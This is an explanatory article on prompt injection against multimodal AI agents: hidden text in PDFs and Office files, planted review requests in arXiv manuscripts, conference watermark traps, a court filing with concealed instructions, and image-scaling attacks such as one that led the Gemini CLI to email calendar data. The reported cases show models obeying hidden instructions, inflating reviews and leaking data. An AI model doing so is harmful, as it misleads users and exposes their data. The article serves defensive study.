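# Security risks to AI agents from images, documents, web pages and audio

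## How agents read images, documents and sound, and why content can act as instruction

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. On its own, it only produces text. Developers turn it into an LLM agent by connecting it to tools, which are software functions that search a mailbox, open a file, send a message or make a payment when the model's output calls for them. Many current models are also multimodal, meaning they take in images or sound as well as text. An agent built on such a model can work through an inbox, a folder of scanned invoices or a recorded meeting. Most of that material comes from people other than the user, and some of it may contain wording that the model treats as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection, a term that covers any input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend.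 The points where an outsider can get input into a system make up its attack surface, and each file type an agent accepts adds to it.

### From a request to an action

Suppose an office worker receives an email with a PDF attached and asks an agent to summarise the attachment and file it. The application, the software around the model, combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the worker's request into a single input. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that requests the attachment. The application fetches the file, converts it into a form the model can process and appends the result to everything that came before. The model then produces a summary and a second tool call that names a folder, and the application moves the PDF there.

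The worker wrote one sentence of the model's input, while the PDF may have supplied forty pages. The model's output after those pages determined which tool ran next and what it acted on.

### The routes into a model

The conversion step varies between products, and sometimes between two files in the same product.

Text extraction, the method that needs the least computation, pulls characters out of a file's code without drawing the page. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web content, uses a typical setup. It parses HTML, the code behind a web page, into fixed-size passages, extracts the text layer from PDFs, and indexes the passages so that a search step can pass the relevant ones to the model. A scanned page has no text layer, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR), software that recognises letters in a picture. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests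 on to many models, uses OCR by default when the chosen model cannot process a file natively. If that model cannot take images either, OpenRouter forwards only the parsed text.

Direct encoding lets a model process images and sound without first converting them to text. In the design that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a separate encoder for each type of input turns pixels or sound into vectors (long lists of numbers). A fusion step combines these with the vectors for the text, and the model generates its output from the combination. An attacker can also add a perturbation, a change to the image or recording that is kept within a small bound so that people barely notice it, but that shifts what the encoder produces. Most research on these attacks involves images or video, which feature in 58 of the 65 works for which the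 paper tabulates full details, while audio features in 9.

Models often receive a PDF as both images and text. Anthropic's *PDF support* page describes a system that converts each page into an image and also extracts its text. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide describes the same treatment for models with vision. From Word and PowerPoint files, however, OpenAI's interface extracts only text, so the model doesn't receive embedded images or charts. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the Claude app analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages. For PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, it analyses only the text, even on the first 100 pages.

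Agents can similarly process sound in two ways. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide describes a chained pipeline, in which one component transcribes the speech, a text agent works on the transcript and another component speaks the answer. A developer can store the transcript and run checks on it before the agent responds. In the alternative design, one model interprets the audio, decides what to do and replies in speech. Encoding audio directly can preserve information that a plain transcript would normally lose. According to Google's *Audio understanding* page, Gemini can interpret birdsong and sirens, and it represents each second of audio as 32 tokens (the units a model processes), or 1,920 per minute.

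### What a person sees and what a model receives

This section covers PDFs and web pages alongside images and recordings, even though they are mostly text, because a person looks at the rendered page while an extractor reads the code underneath. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, describes the simple case of HTML comments, which don't appear on the rendered page but remain in the raw text that goes to the model. It also describes manipulated fonts, which make the letter on the screen differ from the character in the extracted text. From here on, hidden text means text that software can read in a file or page but that a person looking at it does not see.

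What a user sees can differ from what a model reads even when a file contains no hidden text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) treats PDFs of this kind as a separate problem, and Office files have the same weakness. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet in which a cell stores 1,000,000 but Excel displays $1,000, because a common display setting shows figures in thousands. Widely used extractors return the stored number, so the manager approves $1,000 while the model reports $1,000,000, even though neither program has malfunctioned.

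Li analysed ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 31 places in the file format where the output of at least one extractor differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them the extractor picked up content that a person cannot see, and in 12 it dropped visible content. Li then built five attacks that exploit these differences and tried them on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents. At least one attack misled each product. The number-format attack alone worked in at least nine of ten trials on seven of the eight products, which is a substantial effect even though the sample is small.

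Li's attack targets applications that extract text from documents. An application that rendered the page and gave the model the image would avoid much of the problem, but rendering costs roughly a hundred times as much, which helps explain why extraction is more common. The attack also fails if someone compares the file with the model's answer. Li expects the most harm where one person inspects the document and another acts on the model's output, as already happens in CV screening.

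### Why content can act as instruction

This gap explains how an outsider's words can arrive unseen. A model may act on those words because everything in the filing example, from the developer's rules to the last page of the PDF, reached it in one input. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, that the root of the problem is that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions with outside data.

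Some older technologies had the same defect, and engineers fixed it in several of them. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Signaling System 7, standard by the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases have a comparable fix in parameterised queries, which prevent text typed into a web form from running as a command.

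Language models have no such repair yet and may never get one, as David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers do label parts of the input by role (system, user, tool output) and train models to give tool output no authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary.

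In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models to find out why role labels fail. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity as the models read identical passages of web text under different role labels. Because only the labels differed, the probes could learn only the labels' effect. When the researchers then tested text whose style conflicted with its label, the probes classified it by style. Text that sounded like a user registered as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

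That is good evidence for the mechanism, but labels and training still offer some protection. When Ye and colleagues planted ordinary injections in a web page, all but one of the models tested followed them in at most 2% of cases. The researchers suspect that the models have memorised familiar attacks, and note that human testers who adapt their wording still succeed nearly 100% of the time.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, false data could still corrupt the arguments of a tool call. For example, an agent that pays the million from Li's spreadsheet has followed only its user's instruction.

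### Direct and indirect injection

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, classifies prompt injections by how the text reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the adversary personally enters the text into the model's input. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content that the model processes during its normal work, such as the PDF in the filing example. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who may never learn that anything happened. The entry also lists injections triggered by a user action or system event.

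The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They write that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They built small applications on OpenAI models with mock tools for search, email, an address book and memory. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's Edge browser. Text hidden from the user on that page steered the assistant, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation.

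The paper demonstrates attacks but reports no success rates. Its mock tools returned prepared content, and an attack on a code-completion assistant was much less effective inside larger programs. The paper did show that the attack was possible on a product in public use, which was notable in early 2023.

In those tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known type of forbidden prompt, but complied when comparable material came in through a web page. A filter on what the user types doesn't check attachments, web pages or recordings. Extending the filter to text extracted from these sources still leaves gaps, because an encoder may process words in an image or in speech without ever converting them to text that the filter could check. Researchers demonstrated injections through both images and sound in 2023. Even when the filter can check the text, it can miss a reworded attack,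 and David C describes the number of ways to rephrase one as infinite. A filter that searches for instructions would also miss Li's spreadsheet, which contains none.

### What tools and permissions add

If the worker's PDF contains an injection and the model can only chat, the worker gets a bad summary, which can still do damage. In one test by Greshake and colleagues, the compromised Bing Chat got a user posing as a journalist to give a name, then urged the user to follow a link containing that name. But the attack could succeed only if the user was persuaded at each step.

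An agent removes that need. In another of the 2023 demonstrations, a mock email assistant read a message containing an injection, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the injection to the contacts. David C says that if a system has tools, the possible impact is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. The same PDF and model can therefore present very different risks, depending on the agent's permissions. If the filing agent can write to only one folder, the worst case is probably a misfiled or overwritten document. An agent that can also send mail and read the whole drive could, at worst, email the drive's contents to a stranger.

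### How to read an attack success rate

Most studies in the following sections report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Each study uses its own definition of success, so two rates may not measure the same thing.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison of two methods for getting past a model's safety training, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher figure came from picking the best of 392 responses per request, and the lower from a single response. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives about a 98% chance of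 at least one success.

CAISI saw a milder version when it repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had had the same 57% chance of success, 25 independent tries would have raised the average to almost 100%, so some of the tasks must have failed almost every time. The average also combined results for sending a harmless email with results for stealing, deleting and ransoming a user's files.

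Success rates also depend on the attacker's effort, so a low rate for old attacks is weak evidence of safety. Against the same model, the strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that had not been used to develop them.

A person, or more often another model, also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two systems can score them at 60% and 46% even though both have a true success rate of 50%, because it overcounts successes for one and undercounts them for the other.

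Large competitions avoid some of these problems because the attackers are people who adapt as they go. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Participants hijacked every model at least once, but their success rates differed sharply between models. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

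## Hidden text in PDFs: scientific papers and peer review

Journals and scientific conferences choose what to publish through peer review, in which other researchers read a manuscript, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers usually get the manuscript as a PDF and are often short of time. Many venues forbid them to delegate reviews to an LLM, but some reviewers do it anyway. An author who suspects this has a reason to hide text in the PDF for the model to read.

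### The manuscripts of July 2025

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public repository where scientists post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) then searched the site for wording typical of such instructions and found 18 papers containing them, one more than the newspaper had. The instructions were in white type on a white page, or in type too small to notice.

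Ten of the 18 papers contained a request for a favourable review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a review outline for the model to follow, with major strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses that the authors could easily fix. Many of the requests were nearly identical, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied them from one another.

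Lin's count of eighteen is a minimum, because the searches could find only the wording Lin expected, and only where authors had left it in the public version. An author could hide a request in the copy sent to a conference, which outsiders may never see, and delete it before posting the paper. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites, which cover the social sciences, psychology, biology and medicine. The practice may not have spread beyond computer science, or it may require technical knowledge that is less common in other fields.

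One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all the requests Lin found would have helped the author. A trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used an LLM, and an instruction to review a different paper would do that. Lin calls the practice a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fabrication or plagiarism, partly because some authors may have copied the text naively. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, is stricter. Its 2026 policy classes hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers.

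### Did the requests work?

None of this showed that a hidden request had ever changed a review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested whether one could, using 1,000 papers drawn at random from the submissions to ICLR 2024. Ten models reviewed each paper three times on a version of the conference's review form: once with no injection, once with a short injected note praising the paper and asking for high scores, and once with a note criticizing it and asking for low scores. ICLR publishes its reviews, so Keuper could also compare the models' scores with those of human reviewers.

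Five of the ten models gave only scores that exist on the form. Those five recommended accepting 99% or 100% of the papers with the favourable note and none with the unfavourable one. Three others barely reacted to the notes, but they gave non-existent scores in 56% to 70% of their reviews, so they would have been little use to a reviewer. Keuper suggests that models may be easier to manipulate because they are good at following instructions.

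Even without any injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accepting scores to 94% of the papers and Mistral Medium to 99%, compared with 43% for human reviewers. Keuper's instructions had told the models that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions. An author whose reviewer copies the verdict of such a model has little need for hidden text. For these models, hidden text asking for a negative review is better evidence that an injection can control the verdict, because text asking for a positive review could barely raise the acceptance rate.

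In the main experiment, Keuper added the note after converting the PDF to text, so the experiment measured only how models respond to an injection that has already reached them. In a real attack, the note would have to survive the conversion, which Keuper tested separately. ChatGPT and two tools that read the PDF's underlying code extracted white and tiny text, while Gemini's web service did not. Mistral's OCR tool extracted the hidden text when given the PDF itself but not when given images of its pages.

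In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested hidden text end to end by manually uploading altered PDFs to commercial chat services, as a hurried reviewer might. They asked four researchers how they would prompt an LLM for a review and used all four prompts. Most tests used GPT-4o, which reviewed 26 papers that ICLR had rejected. They repeated each combination of paper, hidden text and reviewer prompt ten times. They tested the other three systems (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on only two of the papers.

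The hidden texts had three aims. Two versions asked for a high rating. Two others were meant to leave evidence that an LLM had written the review, either by having the model swap in foreign letters that look like ordinary ones or by having it mention an irrelevant theorem. The last was meant to trigger the model's built-in safety responses so that it would not review the paper.

| Result | GPT-4o (26 papers) | o3 (2 papers) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2 papers) |
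|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10, no hidden text | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Average rating, first request for a high score | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Average rating, second request for a high score | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Review contained the look-alike letters | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Review mentioned the irrelevant theorem | 35% | 99% | 49% |
| Model gave no valid review | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Claude's upload limits allowed only one aim to be tested. In 40 attempts with hidden text written specifically for Claude, it never produced a review.

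These texts were much more effective than the ones in circulation. When Collu and colleagues put the five distinct requests from arXiv into two papers and submitted them to GPT-4o, the ratings didn't measurably change. They think the requests failed partly because they contradicted the reviewer's instructions. The researchers' own texts also included a marker imitating the start of a user's message, which the arXiv requests lacked. Without that marker, the look-alike letters appeared in 5% or fewer of the reviews of the two test papers, down from 90% or more. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model gives text more authority when it sounds as if it comes from the user.

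Differences between the tests can explain why this result differs from that of Keuper, who found that very simple notes worked. Keuper's note came at the very start of the user's message, where instructions to a model normally go, while the arXiv requests arrived inside an uploaded file. GPT-4o also rated the two papers at about 8 out of 10 with no hidden text, so a request for a good review had little room to raise the scores. The studies do disagree about Gemini. Keuper found that its web service ignored hidden text, whereas Collu and colleagues got it to respond to theirs. The service may have changed between the tests, or the way of hiding the text may have mattered.

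So the hidden text in the 18 papers probably had little effect on any reviewer who used GPT-4o, but authors who put in more effort could gain more. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, a paper on attacks and defences in peer review, describe a study by Zhou and colleagues of 100 ICLR submissions and three AI reviewers. A fixed hidden instruction raised scores significantly, and one refined against a stand-in reviewer brought them close to the maximum within a few rounds.

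### How ICML used the same weakness

Lin rejected the excuse that hidden text can be a trap for reviewers, but within a year organisers were using it that way. Their hidden instruction did not benefit the author.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered its 2026 reviewers two policies. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish a review. According to the organisers' account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), everyone assigned to Policy A had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

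The organisers then put hidden text in every submitted PDF, telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who read the paper normally would not see the instruction, but one who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and submitted its review would probably include both phrases without noticing. The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which treats the phrases as a watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a text came from.

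The organisers found the watermark in 795 Policy A reviews, about 1% of all the conference's reviews, written by 506 people. A person checked each one, and the organisers deleted them. For 51 of the reviewers, the watermark appeared in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

The heaviest penalty was the rejection of the reviewers' own papers. A submission to ICML can have a "reciprocal reviewer", someone who reviews other papers in return for the conference considering that one. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions. (The announcement first linked those papers to all 506 reviewers, but was corrected on 26 March 2026 because the other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.) Most papers in the field have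 several authors, so the rejections presumably also affected people who had broken no rule.

The 1% is a lower bound on how often Policy A reviewers broke their agreement, because the trap could miss many violations. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, though some may have read the PDF in a way that skipped it. At 80%, 795 detections would correspond to about 990 reviews copied straight from a chatbot. That estimate excludes reviewers who rewrote the output or removed the hidden text, and the method was public for nearly the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases.

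### The odds of accusing an honest reviewer

For a reviewer who might lose a paper over this, the rate of false accusations matters more than the rate of missed ones. The organisers had compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion,

so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion.

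The chance of a false accusation can be higher than that, because an honest review may contain several phrases from the list. If it contains ten, they make 45 pairs, and the chance that the paper's assigned pair is among them is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 320 million. The reviewer's writing habits hardly matter, since nobody picks the phrases to suit the reviewer. Even someone who writes entirely in stock phrases would have to use the two assigned to that paper to be falsely accused. This is why Rao and colleagues can say that their test assumes nothing about how people write reviews.

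A conference checks thousands of reviews, though, and each check could produce a false accusation. The probability of at least one across the whole set, called the family-wise error rate, can be no higher than the sum of the individual probabilities. If 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, ICML received around 80,000. If each contained ten of the listed phrases, the sum would be about 0.00025. For the actual Policy A reviews, which were fewer, the organisers calculated a chance of 0.0001, or one in 10,000, of wrongly flagging even one review.

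Software that guesses from style whether an LLM wrote a text does far worse. Collu and colleagues cite one method that wrongly flags more than 20% of human-written reviews as LLM-written.

The 0.0001 figure covers only matches that occur by coincidence. A reviewer might also produce a match by finding the hidden instruction and quoting it as a complaint, which is one reason a person looked at every case. A match also doesn't show how much of the review the LLM wrote. Agarwal and colleagues say it proves only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point. Any use violated Policy A, but they say they make no judgement about anyone's intentions or the quality of the review.

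### The dispute over NeurIPS

Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-authored the method and led ICML's effort, shared it with the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS 2026 applied the same rule to all reviewers, who could use chatbots for background research but could not upload a manuscript to one, because that would breach confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers hid instructions in the papers to enforce the rule, and that several reviewers who noticed them complained on social media.

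Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Auer also complained that converting a PDF to Word, as Auer sometimes does when reviewing, can make the hidden text visible. Auer assumed that the first paper's authors had planted the text and at first rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never learned of the mistake.

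Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her and in the version of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for reviewers. She called the approach a "poor mechanism" that won't fix the larger problems of peer review. She also said reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure.

Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and pointed to the hundreds of reviewers caught at ICML. He said that researchers had shown overwhelming support, because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews.

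Shah's figures are good evidence that the method catches people, but they don't resolve Auer's practical complaint. ICLR had just told its community to treat hidden instructions as misconduct, and a reviewer who finds some in a NeurIPS paper can't easily tell whether the author or the conference put them there. The NeurIPS committee said that when reviewers asked, it was telling them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer could still mark a paper down without asking. ICML's reviewers had less to complain about, since they could have chosen Policy B. The NeurIPS committee also told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective, so outsiders can't do the kind of error calculation for NeurIPS that ICML published.

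### A filing in a Connecticut court

Court documents resemble manuscripts in that the writer wants something from a reader who may use an LLM to get through the pile. On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* submitted two documents to the Connecticut Superior Court with white text in their margins. The text instructed any AI system reading them to agree with the filing and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error to correct. Koebler downloaded the documents from the court's website and found the text in 3-point type (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 2026).

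According to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the file on paper. No AI system caught the hidden text. On 31 July the court warned the plaintiff about concealed text and set a hearing. The plaintiff then hid more messages, including a joke and a link to a cartoon on the morning of the hearing.

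*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had not affected any ruling, but that the attempt itself was wrong. The state's new court rule on AI didn't apply because it requires people to check an AI tool's output, and this plaintiff had tampered with the input. Spader relied instead on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings and on the duty to be honest with the court. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which is improper because the other side has no chance to answer it. As a sanction, the plaintiff lost the right to file electronically and must bring documents in on paper, but can continue the case.

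The plaintiff called the text an "audit" of whether the court was using AI, and told Koebler that either no AI would read the filing and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would read it and the audit would succeed. This leaves out a third outcome, the one that worried the judge, in which an AI tool follows the hidden instruction and someone relies on its skewed summary. Lin's answer to the supposed traps on arXiv applies here too, since an audit doesn't need an instruction that favours the auditor. Spader did not find the plaintiff's explanation credible.

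Spader found no American precedent and turned to a Brazilian decision, using Google's Gemini to translate it. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes how two lawyers in that case had put white text in a petition telling the court's AI not to challenge it. The Brazilian court did use AI on its filings, and its system flagged the text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The lawyers were fined about $16,000. Neither case shows a hidden instruction swaying a court, although a successful attempt would be much less likely to be discovered.

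### A quiz with a sixth question

Keuper ran his tests in 2025, as did Collu and colleagues. A small experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how newer assistants handle hidden text. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, each with five questions and an optional challenge. One version had several additions hidden in its text layer, including a sixth algebra problem, a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each received both versions in fresh sessions, with a plain request for a worked answer sheet.

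Neither assistant visibly followed the hidden requests about identity or signatures, and neither repeated the film line. Both solved the sixth problem and pointed out that it wasn't on the printed page. Codex also wrote on its answer sheet that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content, not instructions. Neither added a sixth problem when working on the clean version.

The experiment ran each version only once per assistant, so it can't give a failure rate. Still, the results are consistent with Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks. The requests that Claude and Codex declined looked like attacks, while an extra algebra problem looked like part of the homework. This did no harm here, but as Howard points out, the hidden text still changed how much work the assistants took on. An agent with access to a payment system might similarly treat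 an extra line on an invoice as one more item to process.

### Finding hidden text before a model reads it

Lin found the arXiv papers with a keyword search, which works only if the searcher can guess the wording. To defeat such a search, Collu and colleagues disguised the spelling of words in one of their hidden texts. GPT-4o still followed the instructions in that text in 79% of trials, compared with 93% with the original spelling.

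A better approach is to compare the text stored in the PDF with the text visible on the page. Software extracts the stored text, then makes an image of each page and reads it with OCR. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably invisible to a human reader. This should also expose the manipulated fonts described earlier. Lin recommends that journals run such a comparison on every submission.

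*PhantomLint* (2025) is a tool built on this idea. It compares the two versions block by block, then checks whether any mismatched text reads like an instruction to an LLM. Gharami and colleagues report that it detected many ways of hiding text, with very few false alarms, in a test on more than 3,000 documents, including all the papers from ICML 2025. They also note that it depends on OCR quality and could be expensive to run on a large scale.

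Harris Beach Murtha tells lawyers that white text gets through whether a tool uses a parser or OCR, but in Keuper's test the OCR tool passed on the hidden words when given the PDF file and not when given a picture of the page. Lawyers who want to follow the advice in Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* and check the text layers of their opponents' filings need to compare those layers with an image of the page.

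A mismatch alone doesn't prove bad intent, since text layers also make documents searchable and help people who use screen readers. PhantomLint therefore needs its second check, which filters for instructions to an AI. That filter might well miss Howard's sixth question, which would show up as a mismatch but reads like an algebra problem. The comparison would also reveal a conference's own trap to any reviewer who ran it.

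## Instructions concealed in images

Comparing a PDF's text layer with a picture of its pages exposes most hidden text, but a photograph has no text layer, so any instruction it carries is in the pixels. An attacker can write words on the picture that a person could read by looking closely, or arrange the pixels so that words appear only after software has shrunk the picture. An attacker can also alter the pixels to steer a model's answer without using any words. These three attacks are easy to confuse because the user may not notice any of them, but they require different access to the model and different defences.

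### The experiments of 2023

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) studies LLaVA and PandaGPT, two small open-source chatbots that accept pictures. The researchers first wrote the instruction on the picture, but neither model followed it. They also considered making a picture whose encoding would match that of a written instruction. This is difficult because the image and text encoders come from different models, and no picture produces vectors close enough to those of the text.

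The researchers succeeded with perturbations, which are changes to an image's pixels. They used the model's own calculations to search for a change that would make the reply they wanted the most likely one. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's code and internal parameters. Anyone can download these for an open-source model, but the companies behind most commercial models keep them secret. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the user will ask, and the researchers used plausible questions, such as a request to describe the image.

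In one demonstration, PandaGPT was asked about a picture and replied with a phishing message. In others, the picture made LLaVA begin its reply by stating an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate". A chatbot receives the whole conversation at every turn, so this instruction also shaped the later answers. LLaVA could still discuss what was in the picture, which would make a user less likely to suspect an attack.

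However, the user would see the instruction in the first reply. The researchers also set no limit on the size of the perturbation and reported no success rates. They describe the examples as initial proofs of concept on relatively simple models, and neither model had tools that an attacker could misuse. They also point out that a chatbot with no internet access is still exposed, because the user may upload a stranger's picture, such as the photo in a job application. This applies well beyond the models they tested.

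Models have since become much better at reading text in images, and instructions written on an image, which failed in 2023, can now work very well. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found eight written instructions that each succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. An attacker using this method doesn't need access to the model's parameters but has to hide the text from the user.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

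In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes one way to hide instructions in images. Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. The researchers made pictures that looked ordinary at full size but showed a written instruction once shrunk.

Image-scaling attacks are older than multimodal chatbots. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes a 2019 demonstration by Xiao and colleagues in which a picture of sheep turned into a picture of a wolf when software shrank it. These attacks mainly targeted older computer-vision systems that accepted only one image size. The same method becomes a prompt injection when the hidden image contains a written instruction instead of a wolf.

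Image-scaling attacks work because software that shrinks a picture calculates each new pixel from a group of pixels in the original, and common methods give some pixels in the group far more weight than others. An attacker who knows which pixels have the most weight can set them so that the small picture contains words, while the remaining pixels keep the large picture looking normal. Trail of Bits compares this to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by glancing at it at intervals. If the glances are too far apart, the copy can show a pattern that the ribbon doesn't have.

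Products shrink pictures in different ways, so the researchers first had to work out which method each one used. They then demonstrated the attack on:

- the Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's Gemini models by typing commands
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers
- Gemini's web interface and its programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

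The Gemini CLI demonstration shows the most serious consequence. The researchers had connected the program to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications. The user supplied a harmless-looking picture, which the program shrank without showing a preview. Gemini then followed the instruction in the small version and used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker.

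The program ran these steps without the user's confirmation because its configuration approved every Zapier action in advance. The theft therefore depended on an agent that could both read private data and send it to a stranger without asking the user.

A preview helps only if it shows the image that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version instead, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. Trail of Bits says the attack extends far beyond the products it lists, but it reports no success rates and describes data theft in detail only for the Gemini CLI.

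### Google's response and the researchers' advice

*Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a market-news summary from AllMind AI, reports that Google did not accept that this was a security vulnerability in the product's default configuration, arguing that the attack requires a user to override the default safety settings. Trail of Bits, however, says it applied the default configuration for the Zapier connection, and that this configuration approved the actions in advance.

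Both statements can be true, since they may refer to different defaults. Google can fairly say that its program asks for confirmation unless someone turns that setting off, but a user who copies a standard setup for another service may turn it off without thinking about it. Google's argument covers only the theft, not the mismatch between the picture a user sees and the one the model receives, which doesn't depend on any permission.

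It is unclear whether Google has since fixed the mismatch. Neither Trail of Bits nor AllMind AI mentions a fix, and Google's stated position doesn't commit it to making one.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a product must alter a picture, it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line programs. The company doesn't consider switching to a less vulnerable method of shrinking a robust fix, because the attack isn't confined to the common methods. Its strongest recommendation, which would also help against other prompt injections, is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

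### How well shrinking attacks work on newer models

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, a later laboratory study by Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), reports the success rates that the 2025 disclosure lacks. The researchers generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as leaves and woven fabric, with instructions worked into them, and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The simulated attacker controlled only the picture and had no access to the four models, although the researchers used an open model to select training pictures.

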